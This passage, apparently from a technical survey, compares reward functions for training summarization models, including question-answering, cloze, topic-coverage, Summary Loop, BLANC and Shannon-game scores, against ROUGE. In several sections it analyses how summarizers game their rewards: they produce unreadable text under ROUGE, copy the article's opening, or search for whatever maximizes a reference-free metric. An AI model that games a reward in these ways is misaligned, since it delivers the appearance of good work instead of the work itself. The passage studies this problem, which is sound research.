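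Here $u_i$ is the reader's probability that the summary contains no answer to question $i$. To learn the weights, the researchers took existing pairs of articles and human-written summaries and labelled a question important if the human summary answered it. They then trained a classifier to predict this label from the article, so it can weight questions for articles that have no reference. But the classifier learned what CNN and Daily Mail editors tend to include, so the weights still reflect those editors' view of importance.

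Scialom and colleagues tested whether this distinction matters to people. Expert ratings of a summary's relevance had a correlation of 0.38 with the share of questions that were important and answered, −0.34 with the share that were important but unanswered, and −0.06 with the share that were unimportant but answered. The experts gave summaries essentially no credit for answering unimportant questions, which a reward that weights all questions equally would credit in full.

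Even so, the learned weights raised the whole metric's correlation with relevance only from 0.375 to 0.392. Both versions did better than ROUGE-1, which reached 0.19 with one reference and 0.36 with eleven. Equal weights may do little harm when the metric ranks summaries that weren't written to score well on it. During training, however, the summarizer can learn to include trivia because doing so raises its reward.

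More recent work uses a language model to judge importance. In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier metrics for using mostly questions about names and neglecting "why" and "how". They prompt a model to write 6 to 12 varied questions about the source and rank them by importance. Their documents have up to 27,000 words. For the longest, even twelve questions is only one per 2,250 words, so the content tested depends heavily on what the model rates as important. Their coverage score is the share of questions that can be answered at all from the summary, and a separate score measures factual accuracy. *LongSumEval* agreed well with human judgements on long documents (a rank correlation of up to 0.74), but they used it to evaluate and revise summaries, not to train a summarizer.

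There may be no single correct ranking. Scialom and colleagues give the example of a contract, in which the buyer and the seller look for different information. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) scores a summary for a particular reader. A model receives a description of the reader's role, field and information needs, and lists the information from the source that a good summary should give that person. It then checks the summary for each item.

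*SUMONE* avoids the choice by hiding a random half of the blocks in the record of an AI agent's work from its reader. In the bound, $Y$ becomes the hidden text itself, and the reward approximates the information about it that the summary adds to what the visible blocks provide. Any fact might be in a hidden block, so every fact has some protection, but an unimportant passage counts as much as an important one of the same length.

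### Questions about relations

A summary can keep a name but change its role. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2020) introduces a reward meant to discourage this. Software breaks the reference into triples of subject, predicate and object, such as "Federal Reserve – increases – interest rates". Each triple yields two cloze questions. One removes the subject and object ("____ increases ____"), and the other removes the predicate ("Federal Reserve ____ interest rates").

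The reader chooses among four options, which again avoids the paraphrase problem. For the question with two blanks, one wrong option swaps the correct pair, so that interest rates increase the Federal Reserve. The others replace one member of the pair with a phrase from important sentences of the source, such as "American economy". When the blank is a predicate, the wrong options come from other triples. The reader was a language model that the researchers trained on about 1.4 million such questions, and the reward is the average probability it gives to the correct options. They added this reward to ROUGE with a weight of 0.05, which also raised ROUGE scores, as the next section describes.

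In its summary of the earlier racing article, the model trained on ROUGE credited Jenson Button with Lewis Hamilton's results. The answer choices for the question "____ finished ahead of ____" could be Hamilton and Rosberg, Rosberg and Hamilton, and Button and Rosberg. A reader that relied on the faulty summary would choose Button and Rosberg, and the reward would fall.

The Varna sentence with the reversed cause would probably still pass. Its reference contains two triples, roughly "inspectors – found – cracks" and "the Varna bridge – closed on – Monday", and the reversed sentence contains both. The word "so" expresses the causal link between them, and neither type of question asks about links between triples.

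Huang and colleagues also compared the cloze scores with errors that human judges had marked in summaries of New York Times articles. Summaries scored lower when they replaced or dropped a subject, an object or a clause, or put a fact in the wrong context. Summaries with invented content did not score lower, and if anything scored slightly higher. ROUGE showed the same pattern. The bound would lead us to expect this, since an invented addition doesn't lower the score unless it changes the answer to a question.

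### Questions that join several passages

A reader of a long document often needs to combine facts that are pages apart. *XRAG* (2025), a test of question answering with retrieved documents in several languages, uses four kinds of question that draw on two articles. Aggregation questions ask for a total, comparison questions ask, for instance, whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started performing earlier, multi-hop questions chain several facts together, and set questions ask for a list with items from both articles. To produce material for these questions, a model summarizes an article, then writes simple question-answer pairs from the summary. This procedure would have a gap as a training reward, because the questions can't cover anything that the first summary left out.

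*Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026) also starts from simple questions, each about one fact in a section of a scientific paper. In an audit of 202 such questions from 40 sections, about five per section, the questions drew on 72% of a section's sentences on average, and on 88% in abstracts, results, conclusions and discussions. Roughly a quarter of the sentences in a typical section therefore had no question. The researchers also checked whether each question that combined two papers needed both.

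Jeong and colleagues' training questions each required more than one section of a paper, so the summarizer may need to keep a fact from an early section that becomes useful only when combined with one it hasn't read yet. Requiring multiple sections also makes the reward sparser. If the summarizer keeps each of two necessary facts 60% of the time, independently of the other, it keeps both only 36% of the time.

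However, a joint question doesn't necessarily protect the facts behind its answer. The question of whether Adele or Ed Sheeran started earlier has two possible answers, so the bound covers at most one bit. A summary can get the full reward by stating the answer and leaving out both dates.

Rewarding each passage separately may even weaken the ability to combine them. *SUMONE* includes a test on records of past conversations. Some questions concern a single session, some require several, and others concern a fact that changed over time. The paper compares the trained summarizer with the same small model before training and with CoMem, which learned from the behaviour of the agent that uses its summaries.

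| Summarizer | One session | Several sessions | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| *SUMONE* | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| CoMem | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Training to restore hidden blocks improved scores on questions about single sessions and changed facts, but lowered them on questions that join several sessions. CoMem did best on changed facts and failed almost completely on the multi-session questions. Neither reward directly required combining facts from different sessions, which may explain the losses. But these results come from a single benchmark, and *SUMONE* trained on records of web searches and programming, so the change of material may also have contributed.

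## Did question-based rewards beat ROUGE in training?

The most direct comparison favours question-answering rewards. People rated a model's summaries as far more readable and somewhat more relevant when it was trained on both ROUGE and a reader's answers to questions than when it was trained on ROUGE alone. But this comparison doesn't test question-answering rewards without ROUGE, and the two training runs may have differed in another way that affects readability.

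### The same model with different rewards

Scialom and colleagues started with a small summarizer trained by imitation to write CNN/Daily Mail summaries. They then used the self-critical method to train copies of it with two different rewards. One was ROUGE-L alone. The other was a weighted sum of ROUGE-L and two question-answering scores, which were the reader's confidence in the correct answers and its token F1. The reader was BERT, an early language model, further trained on questions about Wikipedia passages.

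The questions could come from the reference summary or from the article. To compare the options, the researchers used ratings that Paulus and colleagues had collected earlier. Crowd workers had scored three models' summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. These are the correlations with the workers' ratings:

| Score | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Confidence, questions from the reference | 0.19 | 0.23 |
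| Confidence, questions from the article | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Token F1, questions from the article | 0.08 | 0.20 |

All of these correlations are weak, but confidence with article questions did best on both measures. The researchers fitted the weights of the sum to some of the same ratings. The target was the geometric mean of readability and relevance (the square root of their product), which is high only if both are high:

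$$r = 0.86\,\text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27\,\text{confidence} + 0.64\,\text{token F1}$$

Another copy of the model was trained on the same three scores, each with a weight of 1. Three English speakers then rated every model's summaries of 50 test articles.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Reader's confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
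| Mix, equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Mix, fitted weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Human-written summaries | – | – | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training on ROUGE-L raised ROUGE-L by more than four points but made the summaries nearly unreadable. They often began sensibly and then became meaningless. Of the models compared, this one had the highest ROUGE-L, but people rated it worst on both relevance and readability. Training on the fitted mix raised ROUGE-L by only half a point, but it improved relevance by a statistically significant 0.39 with no significant loss of readability.

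### Training on articles without references

When the questions come from the article, a model can be trained on articles that have no reference summary. In three further runs with the fitted weights, half of the training data had no references, so the reward on that half consisted only of the two question-answering scores. To compensate, the researchers doubled the weight of ROUGE-L on the other half.

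| Source of the articles without references | Reader's confidence | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fitted mix, as above) | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Social media posts | 41.54 | 6.60 | 6.26 |
| CNN/Daily Mail validation articles | 41.75 | 6.40 | 6.75 |
| CNN/Daily Mail test articles | 42.14 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

The last run trained on the test articles, though without seeing their references. It measures the gain from training on the same documents the summarizer will be tested on, so it is weak evidence about new documents. The run with validation articles is better evidence. Compared with the fitted mix, it gained 0.54 in relevance and lost 0.56 in readability, both significant changes. The researchers suggest that readability fell because half the data had only question-answering scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same was true of the run on test articles,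 and its summaries stayed readable.

These runs come closest to isolating the effect of the questions, because half of the training used no overlap score and relevance still rose. Part of the gain could have come from the additional news articles, since social media posts brought almost no gain.

Ranking the seven models in the two tables by the reader's confidence gives almost the same order as ranking them by people's relevance ratings, with only the equal-weight mix out of place. The model with the highest ROUGE-L score is the one people rated least relevant. However, seven closely related models are a small sample, and five of them were trained to raise the reader's confidence.

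### How much of the difference comes from the questions?

ROUGE-L has 23% of the weight in the fitted mix and a third in the equal one, so the experiment compares ROUGE with ROUGE plus questions. The fitted mix also had an advantage because its weights came from human ratings of readability and relevance, and some of the rated summaries came from a model that Paulus and colleagues had trained on ROUGE alone. The fitting could therefore account for the damage that ROUGE training does.

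Even without the fitted weights, the equal-weight run beat the ROUGE run by 3.8 points in readability and 0.86 in relevance. Its summaries were less readable than those from the fitted mix, which Scialom and colleagues attribute to the larger share of ROUGE-L. But the share of confidence, which had the strongest correlation with readability, also fell from 60% to 33%, so either change could be responsible.

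The weight of the imitation loss is a bigger problem for the comparison. In the mixed loss introduced earlier, Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, which gives imitation a weight of $1-\gamma$, or 0.0016. Scialom and colleagues tried the same $\gamma$ for their mixed rewards but got better results with 0.5. They don't say which value the ROUGE run used. If it was 0.9984, imitation had about 300 times as much weight in the question-answering runs as in the ROUGE run, which could account for much of the question-answering runs' better readability.

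The researchers interpret the lower $\gamma$ as a sign that a better reward needs less support from imitation, but a lower $\gamma$ gives imitation more weight in the mixed loss.

The gain in relevance is harder to explain this way, because the starting model was trained only by imitation and scored lower on relevance. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the mixed reward improved relevance, but weaker evidence that replacing ROUGE with questions kept the summaries readable.

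### Extractive summaries with and without questions

Arumae and Liu trained a summarizer on a reader's answers before Scialom and colleagues did, in the 2018 experiment discussed in the previous section. Their reward combined the reader's log-likelihood with terms for shared word pairs, fluency and length. On CNN test articles, their summarizer scored 31.4 on ROUGE-1 with questions about names and 31.7 with questions about root words, compared with 30.3 for the best earlier system in their comparison. They trained no version without questions, so some or all of the improvement may come from the other terms, one of which directly rewards the word pairs that ROUGE-2 counts.

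*Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019), a follow-up, added a model without questions. The summarizer now read the first 400 words of an article instead of the first 100 and selected single words or chunks of up to five words. Each article had up to ten questions, and the overlap term counted single words instead of pairs.

| Model | CNN, ROUGE-1 | Daily Mail, ROUGE-1 |
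|---|---|---|
| No questions | 16.4 | 22.3 |
| Questions about subjects and objects | 26.2 | 23.4 |
| Questions about root words | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| Questions about names | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| First three sentences of the article | 28.8 | 22.5 |

The model trained with questions about names scored 11 points higher on CNN than the model without them, but this gap reflects the combined effect of reinforcement learning and all four terms of the reward. The model without questions had no reinforcement learning and learned only from labels that marked which source words also appear in the reference.

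The length term may explain a good part of the gap. Only about 8% of the source words had a positive label, while the length term's target was 15% of the article, or about 60 words. The model without questions may therefore have selected too little text, which lowers recall and therefore the F1 score used for CNN. The Daily Mail scores measure recall over the first 75 bytes of each summary, roughly a dozen words, so total length hardly affects them, and the gap there is between 1 and 5 points. The two columns also come from different news outlets, so this comparison is only suggestive.

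Comparing the three question-based models with each other gives a fairer estimate, because they all used reinforcement learning and the same other terms and differed only in the choice of answers. On Daily Mail, the model that used root words as answers scored 3.5 points higher than the one that used subjects and objects, so the questions affected what the model selected. On CNN, the three models were within 1.2 points of each other, and all scored lower than using the article's first three sentences as the summary.

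Word overlap is also a poor measure of what this reward was meant to achieve. Arumae and Liu tested some of the summaries on human readers, who answered more questions correctly with summaries from the model trained on names than with those from the model trained without questions.

### Adding cloze questions to ROUGE

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of the question-based reward more cleanly by training the same model with the same algorithm on ROUGE alone and on ROUGE plus their cloze score for relations between people and things. Their reader was also much stronger than Arumae and Liu's. Given the important sentences of the source, it chose the correct option for 97% of the New York Times test questions and 95% of the CNN ones.

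| Training | NYT ROUGE-1 | NYT ROUGE-2 | CNN/DM ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.5 | 33.8 | 40.1 | 18.3 |
| + ROUGE reward | 50.5 | 34.0 | 42.9 | 17.9 |
| + ROUGE and cloze rewards | 51.3 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 20.2 |

Adding the questions improved every score in the table. On CNN/Daily Mail, training on ROUGE had slightly lowered ROUGE-2, even though ROUGE-2 made up a third of that reward. With the cloze reward, ROUGE-2 rose by 2.3 points.

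This is a surprisingly large effect for a term with a weight of 0.05. If the reader's average probability for the correct options rises by 0.20, the total reward rises by 0.01, as much as it would from a gain of one ROUGE point. The researchers found the differences highly significant, but their test compares scores across test articles and doesn't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. As a partial check, a second version of the model improved its ROUGE-2 score from 17.6 to 20.4 on CNN/Daily Mail but only from 33.9 to 34.0 on the New York Times.

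In the human evaluation, three judges read two models' summaries of 100 New York Times articles, but the models differed in more than the reward. One was trained with the cloze reward and had an extra network that processes a graph of the people, things and events in the article, while the other had neither.

| Human judgement | ROUGE reward, no graph | ROUGE and cloze rewards, graph |
|---|---|---|
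| Informativeness (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Subject, object or clause dropped or replaced | 22% | 9% |
| Fact missing its context or in the wrong one | 26% | 14% |
| Content not in the article | 9% | 23% |

The fuller model made fewer mistakes about who did what, which the cloze questions test. But the share of summaries with content not in the article more than doubled. The questions would have done little to prevent this, since summaries with such content scored no lower on them. Some of the added content may be true. The judges also marked 21% of the human-written summaries, whose writers sometimes added background knowledge, such as the state a city is in. It is unknown how much of either change comes from the graph.

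### A reward made only of questions

Gunasekara and colleagues used a reward that measures how well the candidate summary answers questions from the reference, and how well the reference answers questions from the candidate. The reward has no overlap, fluency or length term.

They applied this reward to three pretrained language models, GPT-2, BART and PEGASUS, after imitation training. The datasets were SAMSum, which has over 13,000 chat conversations, and XSum, which has 227,000 news articles with one-sentence summaries. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method they chose because it keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

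ROUGE-1 rose for all three models, by 2.0 to 2.7 points on the conversations and by 0.8 to 3.4 on the news articles. *QuestEval*, a separate question-based metric, also improved in every case, but this was to be expected because it works much like the reward.

Six researchers in language processing then compared each model's summaries from before and after question training. They judged BART and PEGASUS on 30 documents from each dataset, with three judgements per summary. The table shows how many documents had a majority for each version. The rest were ties.

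| Comparison | Conversations: before | Conversations: after | News: before | News: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, factual consistency | 6 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| BART, quality | 6 | 16 | 4 | 18 |
| PEGASUS, factual consistency | 7 | 16 | 5 | 14 |
| PEGASUS, quality | 4 | 13 | 5 | 14 |

The trained model won all eight comparisons, and the researchers report that the differences were significant. The judges could see the reference summary next to the document, which may have led them to favor summaries that resembled it.

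This experiment shows that a reward can improve good summarizers without counting words. No model was trained on a ROUGE reward for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that questions are better than ROUGE. It also doesn't show that questions alone keep a summary fluent, because the training method held the models close to their fluent starting point.

### Why ROUGE can rise when the reward doesn't count overlap

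ROUGE rose even though the reward never compares the words of two summaries, because the questions came from the reference. Take the earlier reference, "Inspectors found cracks, so the Varna bridge closed on Monday", and the candidate "The Varna bridge closed on Monday". The candidate answers one of our three questions and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75. If training teaches the model to add "after inspectors found cracks", the reader can answer all three, and ROUGE-1 rises to 0.90 because the two added facts are stated in words that also appear in the reference.

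Cloze questions strengthen this effect. Each question is a sentence from the reference with a word missing, and the reader finds that word most easily if the summary contains the rest of the sentence. Arumae and Liu say this is why their reward brings a summary closer to the reference. An extractive summarizer also has little choice of wording. According to figures Arumae and Liu cite, 83% of the words in the CNN/Daily Mail references also occur in the articles, so a model that copies the passage with the answer will often copy words from the reference too.

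The second half of Gunasekara and colleagues' reward also pushes ROUGE up. If a candidate includes a true detail that the reference leaves out, the question about that detail can't be answered from the reference, and the candidate loses reward. Training therefore discourages extra detail, which raises ROUGE precision. Their marking rule counts letter edits between answers, so it also favours the reference's spelling of each answer.

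With questions from the article, this pull towards the reference should be much weaker. In Scialom and colleagues' experiment, the fitted mix raised ROUGE-L by only half a point, even though ROUGE-L was part of the reward. Higher ROUGE scores after training on questions from the reference thus show that the summaries have moved closer to the reference, but not whether readers find them more useful.

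### Language models and coverage rewards since 2025

Recent experiments usually replace the self-critical method with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The summarizer writes several summaries of the same document, and training compares each one with the group:

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward of summary $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes a summary more probable if $A_k$ is positive. The group mean thus replaces the greedy summary's reward as the baseline.

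The clearest recent comparison with a ROUGE reward doesn't use questions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, to summarize several documents together. A larger model lists key topics for each source document and for the summary. If $M_{ij}$ is the similarity between source topic $i$ and summary topic $j$, and there are $n$ source topics, then

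$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j M_{ij}$$

Recall scores each source topic by its closest match in the summary, and precision scores each summary topic by its closest match in the source. The reward is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, averaged over the source documents. Every reinforcement-learning run also included a length reward, which falls to 0.37 if a summary is twice the target length. In early trials without good length control, summaries had reached five times the target length.

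The datasets were Multi-News, a set of news stories, and Multi-XScience, where the model writes a related-work paragraph from the abstracts of scientific papers. The scores are averages over six runs.

| Training | News: ROUGE-1 | News: topic coverage | Science: ROUGE-1 | Science: topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 0.513 | 25.1 | 0.490 |
| Imitation | 43.2 | 0.529 | 33.6 | 0.480 |
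| ROUGE reward | 41.4 | 0.533 | 35.2 | 0.542 |
| Topic reward | 39.6 | 0.540 | 30.5 | 0.554 |
| Topic and ROUGE rewards | 43.5 | 0.543 | 36.2 | 0.557 |

Used alone, each reward did better on its own measure. The topic reward led by about 0.01 in coverage and trailed by 1.8 and 4.8 points in ROUGE-1. The ROUGE reward also scored slightly higher on a measure that compares the meaning of the summary and the reference, at 0.802 against 0.798 on news and 0.755 against 0.741 on science. Combining the two rewards gave the best results in all four columns. As with the cloze reward, adding a measure of content to ROUGE produced higher ROUGE scores than using ROUGE alone.

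Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to choose between pairs of summaries for 100 examples from each dataset, showing each pair in both orders. On science papers, it chose the topic-trained model over the imitation-trained one 90 times in one order and 83 in the other, despite the topic-trained model's lower ROUGE-1 score. But the imitation-trained model was a weak baseline there, since GPT-4.1 also chose the untrained model over it 71 and 89 times. The topic-trained model was chosen over the untrained one only 57 and 54 times on science papers, compared with 79 and 69 times on news. The test did not include the model trained on ROUGE alone, so it doesn't show which of the two rewards produced better summaries.

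Other recent work has moved towards checking individual facts. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains Llama-3.1-8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o breaks the reference note and each candidate into separate claims, and the reward is the F1 score for how well the two sets match. This measures coverage and support without a reader that answers questions. The training examples came from a sample of 1,000 conversations. The paper compares the trained model with the same model before training, so it does not show whether a ROUGE reward would have done as well.

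Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, kept ROUGE as one part of their reward for summarizing conversations. ROUGE had a weight of 0.5, BERTScore (which compares numerical representations of the words in the summary and the reference) had 1, length had 0.3, and a score from a language model had 1. Coverage of the key information makes up 40% of the language model's score, or about 14% of the total weight.

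The resulting summarizer roughly matched strong competitors on ROUGE and BERTScore. On SAMSum, it did better on factual accuracy and preference, both judged by other models. Before reinforcement learning, Mei and colleagues had also trained it on reasoning written by a larger model, so the reward alone doesn't explain its advantage.

The results given earlier for the newest reader-based rewards, those of Jeong and colleagues and *SUMONE*, show whether training made summaries more useful to a reader. They don't include a summarizer trained on ROUGE, so the best direct evidence on how questions and ROUGE compare as rewards still comes from the much smaller models of 2019 and 2020.

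## Can the reward be computed from the document alone?

The reward can be computed from the document alone if the test is to restore words deleted from it. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained a summarizer this way in *The Summary Loop*, without any example summaries. Scialom and colleagues had already trained partly on articles without reference summaries, but they needed a model to write questions. Laban and colleagues avoided questions because models at the time wrote them badly and nobody knew how many a fair test needed.

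### The Summary Loop, step by step

The summarizer, which starts as GPT-2, reads an article and writes a summary within a fixed number of words. A program then finds the article's 15 most distinctive words and blanks them out wherever they occur. It ranks words by tf-idf (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its simplest form is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w) = n_w \times \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

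Here $n_w$ is how often the word occurs in the article, $N$ is the number of documents in a comparison collection (5,000 news articles), and $N_w$ is the number of those documents that contain the word. If "summit" occurs four times in an article and appears in 50 of the 5,000, it scores 4 × ln 100, or 18.4. A word that appears in all 5,000, as "the" might, scores zero however often it occurs in the article.

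One example article reports that Chile's president cancelled two international meetings after two weeks of protests. The words blanked out include "protests", "host" and "summits". A frozen BERT model receives the summary followed by the article with its blanks, and predicts the missing words. The readers in earlier sections received only the summary, not the article. The researchers had no summaries to train the model with, so they used the first 50 words of each article instead.

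If $A(x, y)$ is the share of blanks in article $x$ that the model fills correctly with summary $y$, the coverage score is

$$C(x, y) = A(x, y) - A(x, \varnothing)$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty summary. The subtraction removes what the model can guess from the visible text. With "Chile" in view, for instance, "Santiago" is a good guess next to the word "capital". On average, the model filled 0.334 of the blanks with no summary and 0.726 with a human-written CNN/Daily Mail summary, so the human summaries' net coverage is 0.392. They supplied about 59% of what the model couldn't restore unaided.

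The subtraction makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't affect training, because it cancels out in the self-critical method Laban and colleagues used.

The full reward adds a fluency score $F$, usually between 0 and 1, from a separate language model:

$$r = 5C + F$$

The reward also includes penalties for faults such as repetition and unfinished sentences. If an article has 20 blanks, filling one more correctly raises coverage by 0.05 and the reward by 0.25, as much as moving a quarter of the way up the fluency scale. Both scoring models stay frozen, because if they were trained alongside the summarizer, the models might learn together to raise the reward without improving the summaries.

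### Why the length has to be fixed

A longer summary reveals more of the missing words. Across three sets of human-written news summaries, summary length had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of blanks the model filled. The model filled 48% of the blanks when given headlines of about ten words, and 73% when given the CNN/Daily Mail summaries.

The Chilean article shows the same effect. With a limit of 10 words, the summarizer wrote "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago", which scored 0.22. With 24 words, it wrote a garbled sentence saying that Chileans "have been canceled the hosting" of the summit, which scored 0.33 because it supplied more of the missing words. The 45-word version scored 0.39.

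The next table applies the reward formula to the average scores on the CNN/Daily Mail test articles, leaving out the penalties.

| Summary | Words | Net coverage | Fluency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained summarizer | 47 | 0.404 | 0.627 | 2.65 |
| Human-written | 58.5 | 0.392 | 0.612 | 2.57 |
| First three sentences of the article | 84 | 0.421 | 0.656 | 2.76 |

Copying the opening of the article earns the highest reward, and only the word limit prevents it, so the researchers trained a separate model for each length. It is unclear whether the trained summarizer was more concise than people, because the paper gives the average human summary as 46 words in one place and 58.5 in another.

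### What the summarizer learned

On CNN/Daily Mail, the summarizer scored 37.7 on ROUGE-1. GPT-2 without this training scored 29.3, and two versions of an older summarizer trained on reference summaries scored 36.4 and 39.5. Copying the article's first three sentences scored 40.3, higher than the new method and much of the work before it.

The training also reduced the need for references. When the researchers further trained the finished summarizer to imitate a tenth of the CNN/Daily Mail references, it scored 38.7, compared with 38.4 for GPT-2 trained on all of them.

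The passages the summaries copied averaged 7.8 words, compared with 14.8 and 25.2 for two rival systems trained on references and 4.2 for human summaries. But only 0.6% of the text was new wording, against 9.8% in the human summaries, so the summarizer mostly rearranged the article's own words. This fits the reward, since the surest way to help a model restore a word is to include that word in the summary.

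The model can give some credit for rewording. Human-written CNN/Daily Mail summaries scored 0.392, while the first 46 words of the articles scored 0.315. But on another dataset, with summaries of about 24 words, the opening words scored slightly higher than the summaries (0.203 against 0.191).

Accuracy was a weakness of the trained summarizer. One of the researchers checked 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had written them. The trained summarizer contradicted the article in 24% of its summaries, compared with 11% for the system that copied 25-word spans and 31% for the third. One article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favour in Britain, and the summary said that couples were opting for them. Such a summary can still help a model fill in "religious" and "services". The Varna bridge sentence with the reversed cause would probably pass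 for the same reason. The summarizer also learned to fit names into a stock sentence, a failure discussed in a later section.

### BLANC and the Shannon-game score

Two measures from the same period drop the list of distinctive words and test the model on nearly the whole document. Both were designed to evaluate summaries, and neither paper trains a summarizer on its score.

Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, take one sentence of the document at a time and put the summary in front of it. They blank out every sixth word if it has at least four letters, then shift the starting point until every such word has had its turn. BERT guesses the words. It then repeats the task with a row of full stops, as long as the summary, in the summary's place. The score is

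$$\text{BLANC} = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}$$

where $n_{+}$ counts the words restored only with the summary, $n_{-}$ those restored only with the full stops, and $n$ all the blanks. If there are 600 blanks, and the summary makes 90 guesses right and spoils 30, the score is 0.10. According to *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), popular summarizers usually score between 0.05 and 0.20.

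BLANC agreed with human ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries about as well as ROUGE did. On a larger set that included human-written summaries, its correlation with the ratings was 0.22, slightly below the 0.28 of a measure that only compares word frequencies. BLANC also depends strongly on length. Its correlation with the ratio of summary length to document length was 0.75, compared with 0.31 for the human ratings. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing the score by that ratio when length shouldn't count.

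The Shannon-game score builds on a test that Hovy and Lin proposed in 1998. Three people guess a document letter by letter. One sees the document, one sees only a summary, and one sees nothing. The number of guesses measures how much the summary helps, but the person who saw nothing sometimes took more than three hours.

Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, replaced the people with GPT-2. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, the token's information is $-\log p$, which is large for a surprising token. Adding this up over the document $D$ gives $I(D)$. Putting the summary $S$ in front of the text gives $I(D \mid S)$, and putting the document itself there gives $I(D \mid D)$. They define two scores:

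$$\text{Information Difference} = I(D) - I(D \mid S)$$

$$\text{Shannon Score} = \frac{I(D) - I(D \mid S)}{I(D) - I(D \mid D)}$$

In their example, a news item about a grey whale's record migration has an information content of 580. A good one-sentence summary lowers this to 482, an Information Difference of 98. The document itself lowers it to 52, a difference of 528, so the summary's Shannon Score is 98/528, or 0.19. The researchers also wrote a nonsense summary using words from the article, with claims such as "Baja was a previous Pacific website". It lowers the information content to 540 and scores 0.08, about two-fifths of the good summary's score.

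The three methods give weight to different things:

| Score | What the model must restore | What counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Summary Loop coverage | Every occurrence of 15 distinctive words | Distinctive words that recur |
| BLANC | Every word of four or more letters | All such words equally |
| Shannon-game scores | Every token | Tokens that are hard to predict |

Suppose a summary raises the probability of a rare name from 0.001 to 0.1, and that of a common word from 0.5 to 0.9. The name adds 4.6 to the Information Difference and the word adds 0.6. Neither may add anything to BLANC, because the model probably guessed the common word correctly without the summary and may still guess the name wrong with it.

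Egan and colleagues tested their scores on summaries from 17 systems. In ranking the systems by relevance, the Information Difference had a rank correlation of 0.66 with expert ratings, compared with 0.41 for ROUGE-1 and 0.26 for BLANC. A training reward, however, has to score individual summaries, and at that level the Information Difference is more closely tied to length than expert ratings are. Across the 1,700 summaries, its correlation with length was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the experts' relevance ratings.

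### Predicting the text and answering questions

Vasilyev and colleagues object to question-based scores because someone must choose from a vast number of possible questions, which requires already knowing the document. Scoring a summary by how well it helps a model predict the whole text avoids that choice, but a subject's weight in the score then depends largely on how much text it takes up. Suppose a report has ten sentences on the history of the Varna bridge and one warning that the footpath underneath is unsafe. A summary of the history helps the model predict ten sentences, while a summary of the warning helps it predict one. With question-based scoring, a single question about the warning could give it as much weight as everything else.

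Selecting words by tf-idf only partly reduces this problem. If "footpath" and "unsafe" occur once each, they may not be among the 15 words. The word "not" would almost never be selected, because nearly every article contains it. BLANC also leaves it out because it is too short. The Shannon-game scores include it, but only as one token among hundreds.

Reconstructing the source is also a weak test for invented content. Jeong and colleagues point out that adding a false sentence to a true summary may not make the source any harder to reconstruct. They therefore test in the opposite direction, comparing each summary token's probability with and without the source. An unsupported claim is no more probable with the source than without it, so it adds nothing to the reward or lowers it. With a perfect model, the two directions would give the same total, because $p(x \mid y)/p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$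 are equal, but with real models the totals can differ considerably.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, object to every score that needs only the document and the summary, because a summarizer also has the document and can search for the text that scores highest. They did this with *QuestEval*, the question-based metric described earlier, by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the score most. The resulting summaries had the best *QuestEval* scores in the comparison, but on one dataset they were among the worst on ROUGE-2. Nearly all the existing systems also outscored the human-written summaries on *QuestEval*.

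Deutsch and colleagues recommend using such scores to diagnose models, not to measure progress. Their evidence that the new summaries are poor comes from overlap scores, which are also unreliable, and they didn't ask people to rate the summaries. But the concern applies directly to training, because reinforcement learning teaches a summarizer to produce high-scoring text without the search.

### Later work that trains on such scores

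Jung, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Distillation for Reference-less Summarization*, used the blanks to select training data instead of computing a reward. A small language model wrote news-style text, and they treated its opening sentences as a summary of the rest. They kept a pair of document $x$ and summary $y$ only if the summary helped enough with the blanked document $x_{mask}$:

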